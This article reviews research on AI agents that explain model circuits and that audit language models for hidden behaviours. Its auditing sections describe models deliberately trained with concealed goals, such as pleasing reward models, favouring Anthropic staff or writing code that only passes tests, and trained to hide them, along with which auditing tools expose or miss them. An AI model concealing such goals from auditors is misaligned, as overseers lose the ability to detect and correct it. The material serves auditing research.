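But GPT-5.4 often couldn't carry out its plans. Common errors across the backbone models included giving arrays the wrong shape, misusing the supplied functions, miscounting positions because of the marker at the start of each sequence, and failing to save the results under the required name. A better set of tools could prevent many of these errors.

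Allowing five attempts should have made the errors matter less. If each of GPT-5.4's attempts had an independent 48% chance of failing, all five would fail only about 2.5% of the time (0.48⁵). Khan and colleagues report that many of its validations still failed at this point, so GPT-5.4 probably repeated its mistakes or gave up before using all its attempts.

HyVE treats rejected hypotheses as ruled out. If a bug makes a test result unclear and HyVE follows the instruction to reject the hypothesis, it may discard a correct explanation and avoid it in later rounds.

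HyVE accepted one of its hypotheses for more components with Claude than with any other backbone, and for the fewest with GPT-5.4 among the three proprietary models. Khan and colleagues connect this to the final explanations, which were generally better for backbones that left fewer components unresolved. However, HyVE judges its own tests, and Claude's plans were often incomplete. Because a hypothesis is more likely to survive an incomplete test, Claude's record may reflect easy tests as well as working code.

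### Agents don't always intervene unless they have to

HyVE's workflow requires the agent to intervene before it accepts a hypothesis. When Khan and colleagues let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, choose its own workflow, it made a causal intervention in only 15 of 31 cases.

In the other 16, it relied only on observational evidence, which is a good reason to make the intervention a required step in the workflow. A required intervention can still be a poor test, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's plans show.

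### An addition circuit in Llama-3-8B

The benchmark's models are tiny, and each performs a single task. To test whether HyVE could explain part of an ordinary language model, Khan and colleagues used a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, as in "A+B+C=". Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) had found in *All for One* that the model does the meaningful computation for such sums in late layers and only at the last token, which receives information from the other tokens in a few middle layers.

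Khan and colleagues gave HyVE a list of ten components for this circuit, so it did not have to search the model's 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers for the ones that matter. Tan, Kabir and colleagues also automate the explanation stage in *Circuit Oracle*. Their agents answer questions about a model by following paths through an attribution graph, which maps features and the causal links between them.

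The earlier work didn't specify what each component does, so Khan and colleagues worked out the roles themselves, using 99 sums that the model answers correctly. The table shows the model's accuracy when they removed one component at a time.

| Component | Role | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 21 | Brings A to the last token | 0.19 |
| Layer 15, head 13 | Brings B | 0.37 |
| Layer 15, head 3 | Brings C | 0.75 |
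| Layer 15, head 31 | Backup for C | 0.98 |
| Layer 16, head 1 | Second backup for C | No drop |
| Layer 20, MLP | Helps with the sum, but doesn't write the answer directly | 0.74 |
| Layer 29, MLP | Output points towards the answer, but is redundant | 1.00 |
| Layer 31, MLP | Output points strongly towards the answer, but is redundant | 0.99 |
| Layer 26, head 3 | Output points towards the answer, but is redundant | 1.00 |
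| Layer 28, head 18 | Output points towards the answer, but is redundant | 1.00 |

Khan and colleagues included the last four components to test whether an agent would mistake a suggestive signal for a cause. The layer 31 MLP is the easiest to mistake for one. When they applied the logit lens to its output, the correct answer was among the top five candidates for 57% of the sums. But the output gave almost the same score to A, B and C and to sums of any two of them. The signal seems to be about numbers in general, and the model barely relies on it.

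The backup heads create the opposite problem, because each looks useless when removed alone. Removing the main head for C lowers accuracy to 0.75. Removing the first backup as well lowers it to 0.41, and removing the second too lowers it to 0.12. An agent that removes only one component at a time can't discover that the backups matter.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the backbone, HyVE did discover the second backup head's role. It first hypothesized that the head was a main route for C, because the head attends mainly to C. Removing the head had no effect, so HyVE rejected that hypothesis and proposed that the head was a backup. It then removed the head together with the two others that carry C, and accuracy fell further. Without the validation stage, HyVE would have kept its first hypothesis and reported the backup as essential.

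Three people rated each description, and Khan and colleagues took the majority verdict.

| Backbone | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude and GPT-5.4 generally identified which heads bring in which number and recognised that some of the later components were redundant. Gemini often treated a component's attention pattern or logit-lens signal as proof that the component caused the answer, even though its instructions also required an intervention.

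Memorization is unlikely to explain Claude's result, since *All for One* appeared after the reported training cutoffs of all three backbones and didn't describe the individual roles. But this is only one circuit with ten components, so the difference between Claude and GPT-5.4 could easily be chance. Gemini's low score is harder to attribute to chance, although its seven errors may be one mistake repeated rather than independent failures.

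Gemini had the best task descriptions on the benchmark and tied with Claude on component descriptions, so those scores did not predict its poor performance here. One likely reason is that Gupta and colleagues trained their models in a way that makes nearly every component in the circuits affect the output, so an agent that assumes each listed component matters will usually be right. In the Llama circuit, six of the ten components have almost no effect when removed alone, so that assumption is wrong for most of them.

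## Does agreement with published findings show that an agent worked them out?

Agreement with a published finding is weak evidence that an agent worked it out. The agent's underlying language model may have read the finding during training, or the finding may be easy to guess. The published account can also be wrong, in which case an accurate explanation gets a lower score for disagreeing with it. Haklay and colleagues encountered all three problems in 2026, when they tested their Claude Opus 4.1 agent on six circuits that human researchers had already explained.

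### The six circuits

| Task | Example | Target model | Published components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | The Mary-and-John sentence | GPT-2 small | 18 heads |
| Indirect object | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 32 | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers |
| Acronyms | "Chief Executive Officer", then "CE", should continue with "O" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads |
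| Coloured objects | A question about the colour of one item in a list | A larger GPT-2 | 27 heads |
| Entity tracking | "The apple is in Box F", then "Box F contains the", should continue with "apple" | LLaMa-7B | 61 heads |

For each component, the agent gets the layer and number, some example sentences, the token position to study, and initial results from the logit lens and the attention patterns. Once the agent has described every component, a language model groups them by function. GPT-5 judges whether the descriptions match the published ones, and a separate score measures how well the groups match those published.

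The agent did no better than one-pass labelling, and its published run on head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 small suggests why. In the first results, for a sentence in which Gregory was giving something to Joseph, the head put 0.81 of its attention on "Joseph". The logit lens showed that the head's output strongly promoted whichever name it attended to, often with a probability above 0.9. A head that attends to the recipient's name and promotes that name is probably copying it, which is the published explanation. For this head at least, most of the answer was visible before the agent ran any experiments of its own.

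### What a matching description can hide

The agent concluded that head 9.9 finds the person who isn't acting and promotes that person's name after a verb and "to". This resembles the published role but overstates what the head does. In the published account, four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer head 9.9 away from the repeated name, and head 9.9 copies the remaining name. An agent that studies one component at a time can easily attribute the whole circuit's function to that component.

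The agent also reported that the head responds to human names but not to companies or planets, a claim that isn't in the published account. The judge can't tell whether this is a new finding or a mistake, because the reference description doesn't cover it.

A lucky guess also gets the same score as a conclusion that survived several tests, even though Haklay and colleagues regard testing and revising hypotheses as the agent's main advantage over one-pass labelling. *MechEvalAgent*, a system for evaluating research agents, does assess the process by checking whether the code follows the plan and whether the results support the claims.

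### When the published answer is doubtful

Head 2.6 in Pythia-160M is the only head that the published account labels a previous-token head, and the circuit's induction heads, which detect repeated patterns, are supposed to depend on it. In ordinary text, however, it mostly attended to tokens other than the previous one. The label may still be right for the Mary-and-John sentences, but an agent that tested the head more widely and described it accurately could lose marks for doing so.

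The entity-tracking circuit raises the same doubt about many more heads. Its published account calls 40 heads "value fetchers", meaning that they look up the object in the right box and copy it to the end of the sentence. Some of the agent's descriptions disagreed, so Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 of them attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples. Three heads show how varied the results were:

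| Head | Attends most to the correct object | Output favours a wrong object | Replacing its activation helps the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

A value fetcher should have a high number in the first column and low numbers in the other two. Head 24.5 does badly on all three. A typical prompt has seven objects, so a random pick would be right 14% of the time, and this head attends most to the correct object only slightly more often. Head 15.5 looks like an ideal value fetcher in the first two columns but is among the ten worst of the 40 in the third.

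These figures show that "value fetcher" is a poor description of some of the individual heads, which are what the agent has to describe. They don't refute the original paper, because 40 heads can fetch a value together even if many of them contribute only occasionally. The team checked the heads on which the agent and the experts disagreed, so it would have missed any head that both had described wrongly in the same way.

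Some heads have more than one published role. Head 11.23 belongs to three of the four groups in the entity-tracking account. In GPT-2 small, head 5.5 is an induction head in the indirect-object circuit, and in the greater-than circuit it picks out the starting year. Both descriptions could be right, since a head may do different things in different sentences.

Li and Subramani (2026) found a related problem in circuits across six tasks and seven models. Within a task, the same components recurred across examples, and removing them could eliminate almost all of the model's accuracy. But removing a different task's circuit hurt performance about as much as removing the task's own circuit. A published circuit may therefore consist largely of components that the model needs for many tasks, and its labels may describe only what those components do in one task.

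Researchers can't always be sure which components belong in a circuit either. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests whether six circuits from the literature preserve the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Circuits that researchers had built into a model passed, while those found in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

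The answer can also depend on how researchers remove, or ablate, the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* examines faithfulness, which measures how well a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. One published circuit scored much lower when the ablations respected the token positions that the circuit specifies, and much higher when the experimenters replaced activations with averages instead of activations from other prompts.

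### Reciting the answer, or guessing it

To find out what Claude Opus 4.1 already knew, Haklay and colleagues asked it to describe the indirect-object circuit without tools or internet access. In the transcript, Claude names the original paper and five of the circuit's six groups of heads. It gives all 16 heads in those groups by layer and number, with the correct role for each. Its only errors are two extra heads in one group.

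GPT-5, the judge, recalled the circuit less accurately than Claude did. It identified several heads correctly but gave two of them the wrong role and wrongly credited the work to Anthropic. The judge's recall matters less than Claude's because the judge receives the published description anyway.

The agent's normal behaviour didn't reveal that Claude knew the answer. It didn't mention recognising the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms. However, the one-pass system called head 9.9 a "name mover", the published name for its group. Neither system reproduced the published account perfectly even though Claude knew it, so an imperfect score isn't evidence that a model hasn't seen the answers.

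Claude didn't recognise the entity-tracking circuit, even when the team asked repeatedly. It still suggested that a model would link each object to its box, store the link, find the box named in the question and fetch its contents, which is broadly what the published account describes. Claude couldn't say which heads do each job, but the agent's prompt includes two clues, the layer and the token position. A head in a late layer, studied at the end of the sentence, is likely to be fetching the answer. An agent that assigned this role to all 61 heads would match the published role for 40 of them.

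Knowing one circuit also makes the next one easier to guess. The Pythia account comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, who found that heads such as name movers emerge at similar points in training across models of different sizes. Five of the roles in the Pythia circuit also appear in the GPT-2 small circuit. A backbone that has memorized the GPT-2 circuit therefore already has most of the possible answers for Pythia and only has to match them to heads.

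### Shuffling the evidence

Haklay and colleagues then tested whether Claude was using its experiments at all. On the indirect-object circuit, they corrupted the results before either system saw them. Each result is a list of numbers, such as a head's attention to every token. They shuffled the list at random and returned a mixture:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result.

At α = 0 the evidence is intact, and at α = 1 only the shuffled version remains. The researchers ran the agent and the one-pass system three times at each of seven values of α. Accuracy hardly changed up to α = 0.7, then dropped substantially for both.

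If Claude had only recited what it remembered, the noise would have made no difference at any level, so the drop shows that the evidence mattered. The scores may have stayed stable below 0.7 because Claude relied on memory when the evidence became unclear, or because the evidence was still clear enough to use.

A small calculation shows that the second explanation is plausible. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the recipient's name in a 15-token sentence and spreads the rest evenly. At α = 0.7, the name keeps about 0.25, while the shuffle gives some random token, perhaps "store", about 0.56. From this sentence alone, the head seems to attend to "store". But if the program shuffles each result separately, the false peak lands somewhere else in the next sentence. The table shows the average attention over many sentences:

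| α | Recipient's name | Any other token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

At α = 0.7, the name still gets more than five times as much attention as any other token, so an agent can find the pattern by comparing several sentences, without recalling anything about the circuit. At 0.9, the pattern is faint and would be easy to miss with only ten or so sentences. Accuracy should therefore drop somewhere between these two values even for a model with no prior knowledge of the circuit.

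But the drop doesn't rule out memory either. A model trained on text about name movers may need only a faint signal to recognise one. It may also abandon a remembered answer when the results contradict it, especially since it is prompted to base conclusions only on experimental results. Running the same test on a circuit that can't have been in Claude's training data would help separate these effects. If accuracy fell at a much lower α there, memory was probably making up for the missing evidence on the indirect-object circuit.

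### Swapping heads instead of comparing descriptions

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's output. For every pair of heads, they swap the weights that determine where each head attends (the KQ circuit) and, separately, the weights that determine what it writes to the residual stream (the OV circuit).

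After each swap, they compare the model's next-token probabilities P with the new ones Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The square root of the JSD is 0 if the swap changes nothing and, with logarithms to base 2, is 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. For example, if a swap changes the probabilities of "Mary" and "John" from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, the square root is about 0.38. The distance between two heads is the average of this square root for the KQ and OV swaps over 40 examples.

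The team then scores a grouping with the silhouette value. For each head, a is its average distance to the other heads in its own group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. Take four heads, where A and B are 0.1 apart, C and D are 0.2 apart, and every other pair is 0.4 apart. If A and B form one group and C and D the other, head A scores (0.4 − 0.1)/0.4 = 0.75, and the average is 0.63. Suppose one instead groups A with C and B with D. Now a is 0.4 for head A, and b is the average of 0.1 and 0.4, or 0.25. Its score falls to −0.38 and the average to −0.31.

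Here are the scores for five of the circuits, with the spread between the agent's runs after the ± sign. The greater-than circuit is missing, probably because all eight of its heads belong to one published group, which leaves no other group to compare them with.

| Circuit | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-pass, average | One-pass, best run | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
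| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 0.21 | 0.03 ± 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 | −0.28 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | 0.10 | 0.07 ± 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 ± 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.28 |
| Entity tracking | 0.17 | −0.13 ± 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.24 |

Random groups score below zero because b is computed from the nearest other group, so it tends to be smaller than a. An average near zero is therefore better than chance, and both systems found some real structure. Neither was consistently better than the other.

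The published groups usually scored higher than the systems' average, but not by much for Pythia or coloured objects. The agent's best run beat the published groups on three circuits, but scores varied so much between runs that the best one may have been lucky. The acronym circuit has only eight heads, so moving one to another group can change the score considerably.

The first row also gives evidence about memorisation. Claude could list nearly the whole indirect-object circuit, and repeating the published groups would have scored 0.21 every time. The agent averaged 0.03, so it can't have been repeating them consistently. The best one-pass run did score 0.21, as an exact copy would, but a different grouping could also reach that score.

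The team suggests using the silhouette value to choose between runs when there is no reference answer. This works only if groupings with higher silhouette values are also more accurate. On the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, the rank correlation between the silhouette value and agreement with the published groups was 0.74. Ignoring ties, the two scores therefore put a pair of groupings in the same order 87% of the time. The correlations for acronyms, entity tracking and coloured objects were 0.51, 0.38 and 0.32. For Pythia it was 0.03, so choosing the run with the highest silhouette value would have been no better than picking one at random.

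### What the swap test can't check

The measure scores how the agent grouped the heads, but not how it described them. An agent that grouped the right heads together but described the name movers as induction heads and the induction heads as name movers would get the same score as one that described them correctly. The measure also covers only attention heads, and the score doesn't show whether the agent reached its groups by experiment, by guessing or from memory.

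If neither of two heads affects the output much on the 40 examples, swapping their weights won't affect it much either, so they will appear to do the same job by this measure even if they don't. This could easily happen with backup heads, like those in Llama-3-8B's addition circuit.

The opposite error is possible for heads in different layers. Each layer receives different activations, so a head's weights may stop working when the team moves them from layer 2 to layer 9, even if the heads in both layers do the same thing. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept and say it doesn't solve all the problems they found.

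### Tests that memory can't pass

The simplest safeguard is to have the backbone model answer without any experiments and score that answer like the others. Comparing the scores would show how much the experiments added. Asking the model whether it recognises the circuit isn't enough, because Claude answered no for the entity-tracking circuit and then guessed its outline.

Statistical tests for memorised text are less dependable. One of them, Min-K% Prob, uses the words in a passage to which a model assigns the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities are fairly high, the model was probably trained on the passage. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes such tests as noisy and contested and argues that the only lasting solution is to keep writing new test questions after a model's training ends. It also warns that an agent with web access can find the answers during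 the test.

Test questions don't stay new once their answers are published. Haklay and colleagues print the published roles for all six circuits in their appendix, so a later model may learn all the answers from that one paper. Circuits built to order, like those Khan and colleagues used, have an advantage here because researchers can make more of them.

*MechRL* (2026), which trains agents by reinforcement learning to find circuits, keeps the comparison with published circuits but adds two causal tests. It counts recovery of the published components as a sign that a circuit is real, because people found those components independently. That reasoning holds only if the agent hasn't learned the published answer and the answer is right. The causal tests don't depend on either condition. Removing the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and a random set of connections of the same size should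 fail to reproduce it. The tests check only which parts belong to a circuit, so an agent could pass them and still misdescribe what each part does.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) scores agents without using published explanations. In each of its 20 tasks, an agent has to find a suitable feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The benchmark then measures the feature's activations on a fixed set of texts and steers the model with it to see how the output changes. It tests ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and runs each task three times to show how much the scores vary. The agents have no internet access, but the model an agent is built on could still remember a feature if its training data included a public description of that feature.

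## Can agents find hidden behaviour in a whole model, and do internal tools help?

Agents can find some hidden behaviours with no hint about where to look, but their success depends heavily on how the behaviour got into the model. Tools that read a model's activations have helped in some tests and made no difference in others. In the largest comparison so far, agents did best with tools that send the target model a wide variety of prompts and don't read its internals.

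### The auditing game

To test an auditor, researchers need a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal or behaviour, and other people or an agent try to identify it.

Anthropic ran a game of this kind with four human teams in 2025. The target model had learned a hidden goal of writing whatever it believed would get high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. This goal produced 52 separate habits. After an open-ended investigation, each team saw one of the habits and had to explain its root cause. Three teams had access to the model and its training data, and found the goal by locating the few training documents that described the reward models' biases. The fourth could only send prompts and did not find the goal.

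People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An agent can replay it any number of times with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can compare how often it succeeds with and without a particular tool.

### Anthropic's investigator agent

In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same game to an investigator agent that could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the tools led the agent to suspect that the target recommended bottled water too often, and a test confirmed it. Anthropic doesn't name the agent's underlying model in its summary of the work.

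The agent won 13% of its runs under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. This mistake is easy to make when the target has 52 habits, because each one looks like a secret in its own right. For example, an agent that discovers the bottled water habit might spend the rest of its run on health advice and never test what else the model does.

Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Pooling helps because each run starts with a different guess, so if one gets stuck on its guess, the others are unaffected. Seeing several seemingly unrelated habits together may also make their common cause easier to find. For a similar reason, splitting a fixed number of queries among separate runs helped GPT-5 find the peak of a hidden curve.

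Even so, 42% is lower than one might expect. If each run succeeds independently 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is 1 − 0.87ⁿ, which is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. If Anthropic pooled more than a few runs, either the runs tended to fail in the same way or the combining agent sometimes overlooked a correct answer.

Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, were key to winning. But the human teams had found that the training data contained the answer, so the interpretability tools may have been useful mainly for helping the agent decide what to search for.

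The win rate may also be inflated, because Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for testing. The agent sometimes lost track of its progress, which matters in investigations this long. In one run that Anthropic summarised, it searched the training data at around turn 126 and was still testing new subjects at turn 780.

### AuditBench: 56 models with a secret

A tool that works on one target might not work on another. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares tools across 56 targets, each trained from Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in a particular context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

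Sheshadri and colleagues made four models with each behaviour. They taught the behaviour through either 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents that describe the model behaving that way. They then trained every model not to reveal the behaviour when asked, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Before this step, document-trained models revealed their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and conversation-trained models on about 9%. The stronger method reduced both rates to 2% or less.

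The investigator runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It writes up to 25,000 tokens and then makes ten guesses, and an LLM judge counts the run as a success if any guess is right. This is generous, because an agent that always included flattery in its guesses would succeed on every model whose hidden behaviour is flattery, without testing any of them.

The team ran this agent 16 times on each target in each of 13 configurations, which were chat alone and chat with one of 12 extra tools. Five of the tools use the target's activations: sparse autoencoder features, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

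Another three tools let the agent prompt the target in unusual ways. With text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering a user. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message. With prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the target's reply. Each of these also has a scaffolded version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, runs them all and returns the results. The last tool gives the agent transcripts from Petri, a separate auditing agent that holds long test conversations with a model.

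| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper's advantage of roughly 17 to 23 points probably comes from the number and variety of tests it provides. It can't come from a stronger model, because the helper is also Claude Haiku 4.5. A single call can produce 100 different tests, and the results don't count towards the agent's 25,000 tokens, so an agent with a helper sees far more of the target's behaviour. Agents that explored simple functions also had trouble sampling widely enough by themselves.

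### Success depended on how the target was trained

The 58.0% for scaffolded text completion averages very different results. On document-trained models, the success rate was 86.6% with the weaker training against disclosure and 82.6% with the stronger. Since the four groups are the same size, the rate on conversation-trained models must have averaged about 31%. A model that has learned from thousands of documents about its own behaviour will readily write more of them when the agent lets it continue raw text. Nobody knows whether an undesirable behaviour in a commercial model would show up as clearly.

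How much internal tools helped also depended on the type of target. On document-trained models with the weaker training against disclosure, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the matching conversation-trained models, and with the stronger training they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

The hardest targets were conversation-trained models with the stronger training, where the average across configurations was 22.2%. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best beat it by only 2.1 points. Each tool had 224 runs on this group, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

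For some behaviours, a tool made a large difference. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoder features about AI governance raised the number to 8, and activation oracles raised it to 14. The agent succeeded in 15 runs with each of two of the scaffolded prompting tools, so it didn't need to look inside this model either.

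None of the internal tools helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling helped in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version (both with the weaker training). The target model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which showed the agent which context to test.

Auditors spend much of an audit searching for a context that brings out the hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes avoiding this search by fine-tuning a limited set of the target model's parameters on a small, fixed dataset. In controlled tests, this revealed hidden behaviours even though the auditors didn't know the trigger and the dataset didn't closely match the behaviour. The paper leaves a comparison with other auditing methods to later work.

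### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent, by collecting its outputs and checking whether they pointed to the hidden behaviour. Several tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent, a mismatch the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never called the plain text completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. With this version, it succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed. When the agent could prefill the target's response, it often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway, so it learned little.

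In other cases, the tool's output misled the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries sent the target only about a third as many messages of their own. Half of these agents used those messages to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that agents with chat alone almost never raised. Petri helped with a model that agrees with users even when they are wrong, which the agent identified in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But the agent identified a model with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs instead of 60. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

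The agent could also see the right evidence and fail to understand it. One model writes code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. One of its sparse autoencoder features was for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about coding and puzzles and missed the behaviour. Another model becomes increasingly cheerful during a conversation. The Petri summaries described this change directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

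Part of the gap comes from how the team tested the tools. In one of the two tests, the judge knew the hidden behaviour and only had to decide whether an output pointed to it. The agent had the much harder task of working out what a feature about programming competitions was evidence of. The team acknowledges that the gap may also be smaller for a more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Do internal tools help when the explanation is missing or false?

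If a model can accurately explain its own decisions, asking it may be enough. An internal tool might then appear useful only because researchers compared it with poor prompting. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models based on Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions using a hidden rule.

Each decision depends on up to four of ten fields. For example, a model might approve a car only if it is red and was built after 2015. A third of the models learned to explain their rule accurately, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and the rest were not trained to explain their rule.

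GPT-5.1 saw ten random decisions from a model, usually with the output of one tool, and wrote a rule for predicting the model's decisions. GPT-4.1 then applied this rule to 90 new cases. GPT-5.1 couldn't choose which decisions it saw, so this tests what the tools reveal but not how well an agent investigates. The table gives the percentage of new decisions that the rule predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

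| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | Accurate explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The model's own explanation was the best source of information when it was accurate, but it was slightly harmful when it was false. Only gradients and relevance patching, a related method, improved on the ten decisions in all three conditions.

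A gradient measures how much the output would change if one part of the input changed slightly. Here, the output is the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". If the model ignores a car's colour, changing the colour hardly affects this difference, so the gradient for colour is small. The logit lens, however, can give "colour" a high score just because the word is in the input.

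Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by measuring what the tools' scores depended on. Whether a field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in the relevance-patching scores beyond what the field's name and value explained. For the logit lens, it explained 2%, while the field's identity explained 47%. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder showed what information the model had but gave little sign of which information it used.

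Relevance patching helped more when GPT-5.1 had less information. When GPT-5.1 was given three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching added about 10 points where the explanation was missing or false. It was better at revealing which fields mattered than at recovering the whole rule. For rules with four fields and no explanation, it raised the score for naming the right fields from 34 to 57, but raised accuracy on new cases only from 57% to 61%.

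Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let D be the observed decisions, V the model's explanation, X a new case, Y the model's decision on it and W the tool's output. For the best possible predictor, the gain in accuracy from W is at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that W adds about Y once the predictor knows the rest. If W adds none, the gain is zero.

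A language model doesn't make perfect use of the evidence it has, so a tool can help it just by making that evidence easier to use. A simple program that had only the ten decisions, and knew the rules were decision trees, reached 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, about as well as GPT-5.1 did with gradients. Some of the advantage of looking inside the model may therefore have come from compensating for GPT-5.1's weak use of the decisions.

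### Testing the tools on behaviour that nobody planted

The hidden behaviours in these tests are artificial. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked instead for strange behaviour that models already had. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An agent, usually running on Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause.

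In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 answers explaining a function called randomNum(max, min). When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names seem to have caused it. CHIVE has produced thousands of explanations of model behaviour like this one with prompts alone, at about $1 to $2 each with Opus. The team warns that many are probably incomplete or partly wrong and relies only on the measured effects of the edits.

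These effects provided a test for internal tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, then judged whether the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. Opus could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in free text.

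None of the three tools improved on reading the conversation alone. This held for both target models and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus. The team also had Claude Fable 5 optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight, without any gain.

The tools improved some answers. On the randomNum problem, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as generating a number between min and max, which pointed to the parameter names. But other outputs were misleading or missed the relevant information. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but Opus could already see both in the conversation. For claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the descriptions stated a causal link between the two only 0.6% of the time.

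This agrees with the *Pando* result, since in both cases the tools showed what was in the model's activations but rarely what caused its decision. The test didn't include gradients, and it deliberately excluded steering and activation patching because a predictor that can intervene could come close to running the experiment itself. The test is therefore not evidence against causal interventions.

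### The case for internal tools

The strongest evidence that internal tools help comes from the original auditing game. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave an auditing agent a natural-language autoencoder for the model with the reward-model goal. Agents with this tool found the root cause more often than agents with the baseline methods. They could do so even without access to the model's training data, so the tool must have done more than help them search for the right document.

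A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first turns an activation vector h into a text description z, and the second, AR, estimates h from z. Training minimises the average squared error ‖h − AR(z)‖². The trained autoencoders account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

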